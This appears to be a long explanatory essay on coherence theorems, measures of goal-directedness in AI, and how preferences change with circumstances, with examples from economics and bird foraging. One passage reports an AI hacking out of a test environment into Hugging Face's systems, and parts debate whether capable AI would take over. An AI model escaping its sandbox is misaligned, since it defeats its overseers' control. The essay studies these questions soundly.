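John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) uses a model without trades, bets or losses. An agent moves deterministically between states for a fixed number of steps, and only the final state has utility. The agent's policy can depend on its current state and the time. Wentworth proves that some policies in this model are optimal only if the utility function is constant.

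Suppose a robot can get from any room in a house to any other in one step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there, although it could have reached the hall or the study. So if the policy is optimal, the kitchen must have at least as high a utility as the other two rooms. The same argument applies when the robot starts in the hall or the study, so all three rooms must have the same utility.

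The general proof works in much the same way. A policy is optimal if, from every state and at every step, it leads to a final state with at least as high a utility as any other the agent could still reach. This gives us a list of inequalities:

U(final state the policy leads to) ≥ U(any other final state within reach).

If some of these inequalities form a loop, such as U(kitchen) ≥ U(hall) ≥ U(study) ≥ U(kitchen), the utilities in the loop must be equal. If loops connect all the final states, only a constant function fits. Otherwise, we can group the states whose utilities must be equal and number the groups in an order that respects the remaining inequalities. This gives us a utility function that fits the policy and isn't constant.

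Here are four policies for the robot when it has one step left:

| From the kitchen | From the hall | From the study | Utility functions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | Stay | Only a constant |
| Go to the hall | Go to the study | Go to the kitchen | Only a constant |
| Stay | Go to the study | Stay | Kitchen and study equal, hall no higher |
| Go to the study | Go to the study | Stay | Study at least as high as the others |

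The result also holds approximately. If a policy always gets within 0.1 of the highest utility available, the kitchen's utility can be at most 0.1 below the hall's. For the robot that always stays put, no two rooms' utilities can differ by more than 0.1.

Wentworth takes the theorem to show that coherence isn't really about money pumps, since the proof doesn't use them. But for the same reason, the theorem can't support the claim that incoherent agents lose things. The robot that stays put isn't wasting anything. It may just have gaps in its preferences, like the owner of the album, and keep whatever it has. The theorem does show that the robot isn't trying to reach any particular room.

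The result no longer holds if the robot can also earn rewards along the way and we can choose them. Suppose it earns 1 for each step it stays where it is, and that ending up in the kitchen, hall or study is worth 0, 0.1 or 0.2. If it moves to a better room, it gains at most 0.2 and loses a reward of 1, so staying put is now optimal, even though the rooms have different utilities. We can make any policy optimal in this way by giving each of its actions a reward large enough to outweigh everything that comes later.

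Wentworth compares this with electric fields. We can produce any field by putting charges in the right places, but only some fields are possible in the space away from the charges. Similarly, almost any behaviour makes sense if the agent cares about what it is doing at that moment, but an agent that makes and carries out long-term plans has to behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over distant outcomes.

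A commenter replied that this assumes most of what coherence theorems are supposed to prove. Such theorems usually start with preferences and derive a utility function over outcomes, whereas Wentworth starts with utilities for final states and asks which policies maximise them. The commenter also thought that an AI could make long-term plans and care about some resource without ruthlessly maximising it.

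Wentworth calls the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. It gives a ranking of final states, possibly with ties, but a ranking isn't enough to choose between gambles, so the theorem doesn't show that the robot maximises *expected* utility. It would be easy to add chance to the robot's movements, but the proof fails if the robot doesn't know which room it is in, because it can't base its choices on the value of a state it can't identify. The robot might also use its surroundings as a memory, for instance by switching on the light in each room it has searched. Ideally, a theorem for this case would derive the robot's probabilities along with its utilities.

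### Does coherence give an agent goals?

Even if capable agents did have to maximise utility, they might still have no goals, as Rohin Shah's twitching robot shows. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah also imagined an AI that predicts the effects of its actions very accurately but doesn't use these predictions when it acts. It seems intelligent, but it has no goals. Shah agreed that nobody would build such an AI, but said this is a fact about people and doesn't follow from any theorem.

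Shah later made the same point by considering a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything perfectly. If AI is dangerous, it would presumably still be dangerous in that world. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would require little more there than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and it would be very strange if we could show from that alone that an AI will take over the world.

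The danger depends on which utility function the AI maximises, and a slightly wrong function need not cause the catastrophe that people often worry about. Suppose the function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and somebody accidentally gives a 1 to a history in which you stub your toe. That mistake makes the function slightly wrong, but it would not lead to a catastrophe.

Grace replied to Shah in a 2021 essay for AI Impacts, accepting that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour but arguing that it can still make some kinds more likely. An agent whose actual preferences conflict with each other has a reason to change, even though an observer may be able to find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

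For example, suppose an assistant program buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for a membership that covers less than the $5 one did. We could say that the program simply wanted to carry out those three steps. But if it really wants you to have a good membership and to keep your money, and weighs these differently each time it compares two deals, it is wasting your money by its own standards and has a reason to make its preferences more consistent.

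Grace compares this with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will give in. Both couples are behaving the same way, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually.

Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to end up with a more consistent version of what it already wanted. Suppose it can't decide between one red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. It is more likely to settle on valuing a red ball the same as twelve blue ones than to develop a desire for some exact sequence of trades. It will then pursue its goals more effectively because it wastes less effort working against itself. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about how agents change, and the theorems neither support nor contradict it.

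It is also unclear how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts, an agent would change itself only if it could notice the conflict, the likely loss was big enough to bother about, it responded by wanting to be coherent, and it could change its own preferences. An agent could instead decide that losing the money was a good thing, since it agreed to every trade. Designers who lose money because of a program's inconsistencies may fix them even if the program can't. But people have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still make the Allais choices, which suggests that the pressure is sometimes weak.

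In the discussion of Grace's AI Impacts essay, it turned out that Shah and Grace agreed about most of this. Both thought that coherence could turn an agent that weakly has goals, in the sense that it is sometimes drawn towards certain outcomes, into one that pursues them consistently. Shah had been objecting to an earlier step, from the claim that an agent is intelligent to the claim that it has any goals at all. (Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody has explained what the preferences inside such an agent are supposed to be.)

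Yudkowsky thinks Shah missed the point of the original argument. In a later comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky considered an AI that learns by trial and error and is graded on its results. If it runs round in circles, it will get worse grades, and training will tend to remove the habit. An AI could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories in which it goes round in circles, but training would remove that preference too. By the time of the comment, an AI had hacked its way out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with thoroughly incoherent preferences couldn't have done this.

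This argument is about what training produces, so it doesn't depend on the first premise of the coherence argument. It is also a good reason to expect AI systems to be fairly coherent at the tasks they train on. But training only removes circles that affect the grade. A delivery robot graded only on whether a parcel arrives within ten minutes can spend a minute going in circles and get the same grade if it still arrives on time. An AI may also be consistent about its task but have gaps or cycles in preferences that the training never tests.

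Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, replied that Yudkowsky's argument has two parts. The first is that the AI cares about outcomes, and the second is that a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. Shah's point was that the second part doesn't work without the first. Training AI systems on results is one reason to believe the first, and Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But this is a prediction about how people will build AI, and it may not be inevitable. Byrnes thinks this leaves an important opening for people trying to make AI safe.

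To show that the first part can fail, Byrnes imagines a class of teenagers who trade stocks with pretend money. None of them cares about finishing with a lot of it, but they all enjoy making the prices match their favourite silly numbers, such as 69 and 666. The market will be full of easy chances to profit that nobody takes.

Another commenter replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money, and that anyone who traded consistently would come to dominate the market. But that depends on some of the class wanting to make money, since otherwise nobody would take the profits.

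## How can a useful utility description be told from an empty one?

A utility description is useful if it helps us predict what something will do, and empty if it would fit whatever the thing did. Since we can fit a utility function to any behaviour, a good fit doesn't show that the description is useful. We also have to compare the description with other ways of predicting the same behaviour.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test of this kind. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to make predictions. In the physical stance, we start from what a thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it will work as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want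 in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so, even if we know nothing about its circuits.

On Dennett's view, something really does have beliefs and desires if the intentional stance lets us make many reliable predictions about its behaviour. Astrology also produces predictions about people, but they come true only by luck or because they are so vague that almost any event would confirm them. Dewey's function, which assigns 1 to whatever the agent's policy prescribes, doesn't help us predict anything either.

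Dennett applies the intentional stance widely, to clams, thermostats and even lightning. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Bennett looks for behaviour that only a goal can unify. An animal may seek food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. A physiological account is unlikely to reveal what these have in common, but saying that the animal is looking for food does. An ordinary thermostat has one response to one kind of reading, so there is very little for a goal to unify.

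### Comparing lengths

We can make the test more precise by comparing description lengths. Suppose a robot in a maze of 10,000 squares always takes the shortest route to its charger, and we want to describe its behaviour to someone who has a map. A list with one of four directions for each square takes 20,000 bits. Naming the charger's square takes only 14 bits, plus perhaps 5,000 for a program that finds shortest routes. If somebody moves the charger, we would need a new list of directions if we had used the first description, but would only have to change the 14 bits in the second.

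Ronny Fernandez used this idea to reply to Rohin Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez argues that a system's behaviour seems goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model the system as a utility maximiser. That model may be best because it saves time. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code by hand, but it's much quicker to ask what you would do if you wanted to win. The model may also be best because it gives the shortest program that predicts the behaviour. Modelling the twitching robot as a utility maximiser neither saves time nor gives the shortest program.

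Shah replied that if we use this to argue that AI is dangerous, the same argument would apply to laptops. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. The time-saving test depends on what the observer knows, so a laptop could pass it for its owner but not for an engineer. The length test avoids this problem but has others.

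### How much better than chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

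1. Choose a candidate utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. Here, these policies go towards the cheese with some fixed probability, whichever side it is on.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse, by averaging the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The best is the 80 per cent policy, which scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
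4. Subtract the score for guessing at random, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The result is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that went there 60 per cent of the time would score 0.02.

The second step uses the most random policies so that we assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. In general, these policies choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the policy gets closer to always choosing the best action. For a sequence of decisions, we calculate the expected utilities with a modified Bellman equation.

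The score also measures how much shorter a record of the agent's choices can be. If we record the mouse's choices in a code that expects it to go to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, we save about 0.28 bits per choice, or 28 bits over a hundred choices. But the measure doesn't include the length of the utility function itself, so something else has to rule out functions like Dewey's. MacDermott and colleagues do this by fixing the outcomes in advance and leaving out the agent's own actions. If the utility function could depend on those actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. For this reason, they don't think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be very informative.

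If we don't know the agent's goal, we can try every utility function over the chosen outcomes and take the highest score. The mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care, so we only need to consider three cases.

MacDermott and colleagues proved three properties of the measure. First, the score doesn't change if the utilities are multiplied by any number except zero or a constant is added to them. The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. Second, the score is never negative. It is 0 for an agent that chooses completely at random, and reaches its maximum if the agent follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Third, an agent always scores 0 for a utility function whose value its decisions can't affect.

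They tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they raised the share of non-optimal moves from 10 to 90 per cent, the score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to almost 0, and the highest score they found for any utility function over the squares fell from 26.1 to 0.09. The gap between the two scores at 10 per cent is surprisingly large, possibly because the measure is based on the assumption that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else.

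In another experiment, the agent always moved optimally but the number of goal squares varied.

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Best score found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal usually lowered the score for the actual reward, because more policies do well on an easy goal and success is therefore weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at it. However, the score rose slightly from three squares to four. The best score found stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well. The search used a neural network and can miss the best function, which is presumably why the first row has a lower number on the right.

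### Agents and devices

Random guessing is a weak rival. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead compare the hypothesis that something has a goal with the hypothesis that it simply reacts to its inputs. Starting with even odds, they use Bayes' rule to find

P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour if agent) / [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)].

The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, and chose its paths themselves. A device looks up each move based on its last move and what is in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, but makes mistakes at an unknown rate.

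| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because it contains more moves and the device description explains them badly. Neither the goal description nor the device description explains the random moves well, though the device description explains them slightly better.

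On another path, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It looked like a device if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, but overwhelmingly like an agent if an agent could change goals. So the answer depends on which kinds of agent and device we compare.

### The planner is a device too

Orseau and colleagues' devices were simple lookup tables, but a program that plans a route to a balloon also turns inputs into outputs, so we could count it as a device. If we allow every possible program, we can turn any agent into a device by combining its utility function with a general planning program, which adds only a fixed amount to the description's length. We can also turn any device into an agent with Dewey's construction, which adds only a short instruction to the policy. The shortest device and agent descriptions of a behaviour therefore differ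 in length by at most a constant, however complicated the behaviour is.

Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for running time as well as length, so that a slow planner no longer counts as a simple device. But an agent's planning still carries no penalty, so now everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of the utility function. This helps correct the bias, but it's hard to see why the factor should be two.

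Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has a measure that compares the length of a utility function with the length of the policies that achieve it. Leaving out the agent's beliefs, for which the full version also charges, we can write it as

g(π) = the largest value, over all utility functions U, of [length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as π on U] − [length of U].

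An agent scores high when some goal has a short description but every policy that achieves it as well as the agent does is long. Dewey's function adds nothing to the score because it is about as long as the policy it contains. AIXI's score is infinite because no computer program can do as well as AIXI.

The planner is a problem here too. In the discussion of Kosoy (2023), *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, a reader pointed out that a short program could approximate AIXI by searching an enormous number of possibilities, since such a number can be quick to write down. The program would pursue its goal extremely well but get a low score. Kosoy agreed, and expects the version that counts only program length to be a toy model and a more realistic one to count computation as well.

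### Picking goals at random

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy. We could pick a reward function at random and find the best policy for it, or we could just pick a policy at random. Their measure is the ratio

G(π) = P(π if we pick a reward function) / P(π if we pick a policy).

For example, suppose a robot lives in two rooms, a kitchen and a study. It can stay where it is or move to the other room, and each room has a random reward. If the kitchen has the higher reward, the robot should go there and stay, and if the study does, it should go to the study and stay. Each of these two policies has a 1/2 chance of being the best for a random reward function, but only a 1/4 chance of being picked at random from the four possible policies, so each scores 1/2 ÷ 1/4 = 2. The other two policies, always staying in the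 starting room and always switching rooms, are optimal only if the rewards are exactly equal, so they score 0.

Xu and Rivera also use a version that favours simple goals by assigning rewards to only a few states or moves. For larger problems, they train a program to estimate the chance that a policy came from a reward function. If the estimate is 80 per cent, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

In small random environments, the program could often distinguish the two kinds of policy, mainly by checking whether the policy got stuck in one state. But in a taxi-driving game, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that it drove in pointless loops, and its score hardly changed. They also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on either every word fragment in a text or only one at random, to stand in for frequent and rare rewards. A program could often use the model's internal activity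 to identify which training it had received, even on a new set of maths problems. The training therefore left a trace in the model, but this doesn't show that either version had a goal.

### Four scores for a thermostat

These measures disagree about a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise.

| Measure | What it compares the goal with | Score for the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
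| MacDermott and colleagues | Random choice | The maximum, in an ordinary room |
| Orseau and colleagues | A mechanical rule | About even odds |
| Kosoy | The shortest policy that does as well | About 0 |
| Xu and Rivera | A policy picked at random | 0 or 4/3, depending on the states |

The thermostat keeps the room near 19 degrees much better than a coin toss would, so it gets the maximum score on the first measure. But the score depends on the test conditions. If we kept the room cold and held a match under the sensor half the time, the thermostat would set the heating correctly only half the time, no better than a coin toss, and would score 0.

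Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "heat the room if it's cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The thermostat scores near 0 on Kosoy's measure because its own rule is already very short.

The thermostat's score on Xu and Rivera's measure depends on how we describe the room. If the only states are "warm" and "cold" and the heating moves the room between them, the thermostat always switches states, so it scores 0. If the states are instead 18, 19 and 20 degrees, and each step moves the room up or down one degree within that range, the thermostat's policy is best whenever 19 has the highest reward and 18 the next highest, which has a 1/6 chance. There are eight possible policies, so the score is (1/6)/(1/8) = 4/3. Xu and Rivera argue more generally that policies that look only one step ahead will tend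 to score low, because many other policies take the same next step.

We can't use Dennett's test to choose among these scores, because it doesn't specify which alternatives the intentional stance has to beat. The coin toss is too easy to beat if we want to know whether we learn more from attributing a goal to the thermostat than from its wiring.

### A stone that craves cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine replacing MacDermott and colleagues' mouse with a stone. A stone can't move, so we can't distinguish a stone that wants cheese and is doing all it can to get it from one that doesn't care about cheese.

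They concede that the measure may already handle this case, because the stone can't affect whether it gets the cheese and so scores 0. A hungry mouse in a box with no cheese also scores 0, though it may want cheese badly, because nothing it does in the box could show this. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals.

A more serious objection is that many goals fit the same behaviour. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop it feeling hungry. We could test some of these by swapping the cheese for other food, but there is always a more detailed goal that we haven't tested. Identifying the goal is harder still when two mice compete for the cheese, because one might walk away as a bluff. To predict either mouse, we have to model what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly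 become unmanageable.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, and isn't a property of the system alone. That seems right, but once we have fixed the outcomes, the rival description and the test conditions, whether the goal predicts better is a matter of fact, not taste. Dennett similarly thought that beliefs are objective, although we can discern them only by adopting the intentional stance.

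If those terms are set badly, everything can still count as an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, start by defining an agent as something that responds rationally to a utility function in every setting. They point out that if we allow any utility function, everything is an agent, and that a constant function makes no false predictions only because it is compatible with any behaviour.

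They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also changes its policy between at least two settings. A rock and an ordinary thermostat both fail this test. If we rewired the heater so that switching it on cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the extra condition doesn't rule out constant utility functions, so something that changed its policy for no reason would still pass.

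### Short in which language?

The length of a description also depends on the language we write it in. We could invent a programming language with a single symbol for Dewey's function for the twitching robot, and the robot's utility description would then be extremely short.

The standard reply, which Fernandez also gives, is that the choice of language can change lengths only by a limited amount. If we have a program that translates language B into language A, then for any behaviour x,

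length of x in A ≤ length of x in B + length of the translator.

The translator's length is the same for every x, so it hardly matters when one description is far longer than the other. But a thermostat's rule and its goal might each take 50 bits, while the translator takes thousands. Which of the two is shorter could then depend on the language. We can insist on an ordinary programming language, but that is a judgement about which languages are reasonable, much like Broome's judgement about which outcomes to count as different.

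More data doesn't always help either. Orseau and colleagues point out that starting assumptions affect predictions less as we see more behaviour. But if two descriptions predict exactly the same actions, each new action supports both equally, and the difference in their lengths stays the same. We could watch the robot in the maze for a year without learning whether to describe it by its goal or by a list of directions. Moving the charger would help, because the two descriptions would then predict different routes.

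## Why do an agent's preferences change with circumstances when its values do not?

An agent's preferences between options depend on what it wants and on what each option would lead to. If we move a robot's charger, the robot takes a different route, but it is still trying to reach the charger. A person who buys water in the desert but not by a river may want the same things in both places.

To state this exactly, let u(x) be the utility of an end x, which is something the agent wants for its own sake. Let a be an option, and let c be the circumstances, such as prices, distances and the condition of the agent's body. The option's induced utility is the utility of the best end the agent can reach by taking it:

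v(a, c) = the highest u(x) among the ends x that a can lead to in circumstances c.

(If chance plays a part, v is the expected utility of the best plan that starts with a.)

While circumstances stay the same, v gives each option one number, and the agent picks the option with the highest number. An observer who saw only these choices could treat v as the agent's utility function and predict the agent's choices well. But when circumstances change, v may rank the options differently even though u hasn't changed, and the observer would then think the agent had changed its mind.

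### A second cup of water

Suppose reaching the oasis alive is worth 1,000 to the desert traveller, and each pound he keeps is worth 1. He has heirs, so the money counts even if he dies. With his last cup he has a 90 per cent chance of getting there. A water-seller offers him a second cup for £50, which would raise the chance to 99 per cent. The extra 9 percentage points are worth 90, so he gains 40 by buying. If he were by the river, he would survive either way, so the same purchase would cost him 50 and gain him nothing.

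His choice changes, but survival is still worth 1,000 to him and a pound is still worth 1. We can also use these two numbers to predict what he would do elsewhere. He should pay no more than £10 for a second cup close to the oasis, where it would only raise his chance of survival from 98 to 99 per cent.

Thirst may matter too. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, water is more rewarding when we are thirsty, just as warmth is more rewarding when we are cold, though Böhm-Bawerk thought the water tasted just as good by the river as in the desert. If pleasure is one of the traveller's ends, a cup of water gives him more of it in the desert, even if he wants pleasure no more than he did by the river.

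### Moving the charger

The delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and 0.2 for each step it idles when low on charge, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the charger is one step away, the robot should always recharge when low.

Now suppose somebody moves the charger, so that recharging takes n steps. A robot that idles for ever once it is low still has V(low) = 2, so V(charged) = 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Going to the charger beats this if

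0.9ⁿ × 2.8 > 2, or 0.9ⁿ > 0.714.

Since 0.9³ is 0.729 and 0.9⁴ is 0.656, the robot should recharge if the charger is at most three steps away and idle if it is further.

| Steps to the charger | V(charged) | Value of recharging when low | Value of idling when low | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 4.46 | Recharge |
| 2 | 3.69 | 2.99 | 2.89 | Recharge |
| 3 | 2.91 | 2.12 | 2.11 | Recharge |
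| 4 | 2.80 | 1.84 | 2.00 | Idle |

The rewards are the same in all four rows. Even with the charger four steps away, the robot would be better off charged than low, by 2.8 to 2, but the trip takes too long to be worth it. Someone who didn't know about the charger might think the robot had come to like resting.

### Can tastes stay the same for ever?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker wanted to explain changes in human behaviour in much the same way. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Stigler and Becker thought it more useful for an economist to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes than to end the explanation at a change in taste.

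"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (Stigler and Becker, 1977) assigns utility to the things people want, not directly to the goods they buy. People produce those things by combining goods with their time and skills, and the utility function over them stays fixed. For example, a listener can produce music appreciation from an hour of music and some knowledge of how to listen.

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker attributed this to accumulated skill, which they called "consumption capital", rather than to a change in underlying tastes. Suppose an hour of cards always gives someone 3 units of enjoyment, while an hour of music gives them 1 unit as a novice and 5 once they have learned to listen. They will move from cards to music as they gain experience, although a unit of enjoyment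 is worth the same to them throughout. A novice who looks ahead might also listen to more music than their current enjoyment justifies, to build that skill.

Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use makes each dose less effective. Suppose a dose first gives a user 10 units of euphoria, and later only 5. The user might go from one dose to 1.6 doses and get 8 units. They now use more heroin and get less euphoria, but they needn't want euphoria any more than before.

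Stigler and Becker's theory also predicts that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will have a relatively small effect on how much addicts use, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one will have a relatively large effect. This prediction could turn out to be false, so the theory is more than a decision about how to use the word "taste".

Stigler and Becker also held that tastes are much the same from person to person, which is harder to believe. A later paper with the same title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), reports a randomised field experiment in which people differed considerably at any one time in risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence. Defenders of Stigler and Becker's view could attribute these differences to skills or past experience, but they would need to specify which skills or experiences.

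### Packing before you know where you are going

Induced utilities can break the axioms of expected utility, even if the agent maximises expected utility over its ends. The problem arises when the agent has to make plans before it learns how a gamble turned out. *Temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, by David Kreps and Evan Porteus (1979), is the standard reference.

Suppose a holidaymaker has to pack either warm clothes or light ones. Cardiff is worth 11 with warm clothes and Bangkok 10 with light ones, but either city is worth 0 with the wrong clothes.

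| Ticket | Pack warm clothes | Pack light clothes | Induced utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Bangkok | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin toss between them, after packing | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

The holidaymaker prefers a ticket to Cardiff to a ticket to Bangkok. If each ticket is mixed with an even chance of Bangkok, the Cardiff ticket becomes the coin toss between the two cities, worth 5.5, and the Bangkok ticket is unchanged, worth 10. The holidaymaker now prefers the Bangkok ticket. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function over the two cities can represent these preferences between tickets.

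The holidaymaker has done nothing wrong. They are maximising expected utility if we count their clothes as part of the outcome. If the coin toss happens before they pack, the toss is worth 10.5, halfway between the utilities of the two cities, and the violation disappears.

The Allais choices could have a similar cause. Suppose someone must decide before the draw whether to book a $2,400 holiday. Booking early saves them $100, but if they book and then can't pay, they lose $1,000. Otherwise, their utility is just dollars.

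| Option | If they book | If they wait |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| Risky option | 2,498 | 2,409 |
| 34 winning tickets | 190 | 816 |
| 33 winning tickets | 188 | 825 |

With either of the first two options they should book, and the safe one is better by 2. With either set of tickets they should wait, and the 33 tickets are better by 9. So they make both choices that Allais found puzzling. We could test this explanation by letting them book after the draw at the same discount. The risky option would then be worth 2,508, more than the safe one, so their preference for safety should vanish. If it remains, they may be giving extra weight to bad outcomes, as in Buchak's theory.

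In *Induced Preferences and Decision-Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Milne and Kelsey prove a related result about someone who obeys the standard axioms but can also take hidden actions that affect the chances of the outcomes. To an outsider, this person can seem to have degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. If the chances are objective, the person can seem to weight outcomes by how good they are compared with the others.

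People may also care about when they find something out, even if they can't act on it. Someone might want an exam result today rather than next week just to stop worrying. Kreps and Porteus (1978) gave axioms for such preferences in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, and pointed out that no single utility function over the payoffs can represent them.

### Starlings that seemed irrational

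Biologists testing whether animals choose consistently have to account for changes in hunger. A person may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences aren't irrational, because the meal has changed how hungry the person is. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) uses this example to introduce its experiments with starlings.

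The starlings could choose a large amount of food after a long delay or a small amount after a short one. Both options gave the same amount of food per second of delay. A third option, the decoy, gave only half as much per second. If the birds have a fixed ranking, adding a decoy shouldn't make them choose either main option more often. But earlier studies had found that decoys changed animals' choices, and some researchers had concluded that animals value each option by comparing it with whatever else is available.

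Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that the birds were just less hungry. Nobody can explain the options to a starling, so it has to learn about them by eating, and one decoy provided more food than the other over a whole session. The researchers therefore ran three tests:

- With no decoys, they gave the birds extra food to imitate the effect of each decoy. The birds preferred the larger, slower reward more strongly when they had eaten less.
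- Six birds trained with the decoys and no correction for how much they ate. Their preferences seemed to shift in the same direction, although the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.
- Another six trained with the decoys and got extra food to even out their intake. Their preferences showed no detectable shift.

In the uncorrected group, the birds chose the smaller, quicker reward more often from three options than from two, which looks irrational. This difference appeared only when the researchers compared sessions in which the birds had eaten different amounts. When the birds had eaten the same amount, adding the third option, the decoy, made no detectable difference.

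The researchers tested only six birds, so they might have missed a small effect of the decoy. They suggest that hunger might also explain some other inconsistencies in animal choice, though they don't think it explains all of them. In one experiment, for example, some grey jays took more risks than others to get three raisins instead of one. The bolder jays had collected about 25 raisins beforehand, and the more cautious ones about 62.

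### Juncos that gamble when they are hungry

A small bird in winter has to eat enough during the day to survive the night. Suppose it has time for one more visit to a feeder. One feeder always gives four seeds, and the other gives one or seven with equal chances. If the bird needs three more seeds, the first feeder guarantees survival and the second gives it only an even chance. If it needs six more, the first feeder guarantees death and the second still gives it an even chance. A bird whose only goal is survival should therefore avoid the gamble in the first case and take it in the second.

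The ecologist Thomas Caraco tested this idea on juncos, which are small North American birds, in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (1981). He first calculated that a bird needed 602 more seeds between nine in the morning and lights out, eight and a half hours later. Some birds went without food for an hour and then got 120 seeds an hour, which would total 900 by lights out. Others went without food for four hours and then got 60 an hour, which would total 270. In each test, a bird made 25 choices between a fixed number of seeds and a gamble that gave the same number on average.

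| Food for the day | Tests | Preferred the fixed number | Preferred the gamble | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than enough | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| About enough | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Too little | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

Caraco and colleagues found the same pattern in yellow-eyed juncos in 1980. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* explains that they fitted a utility function over seeds to each bird's choices. When a bird was well fed, each extra seed added less utility than the one before, and when it was short of food, each extra seed added more. If the bird's end is survival, a single utility function over survival can account for both cases, whereas treating the seed functions as its values would imply that its values changed when it missed a meal.

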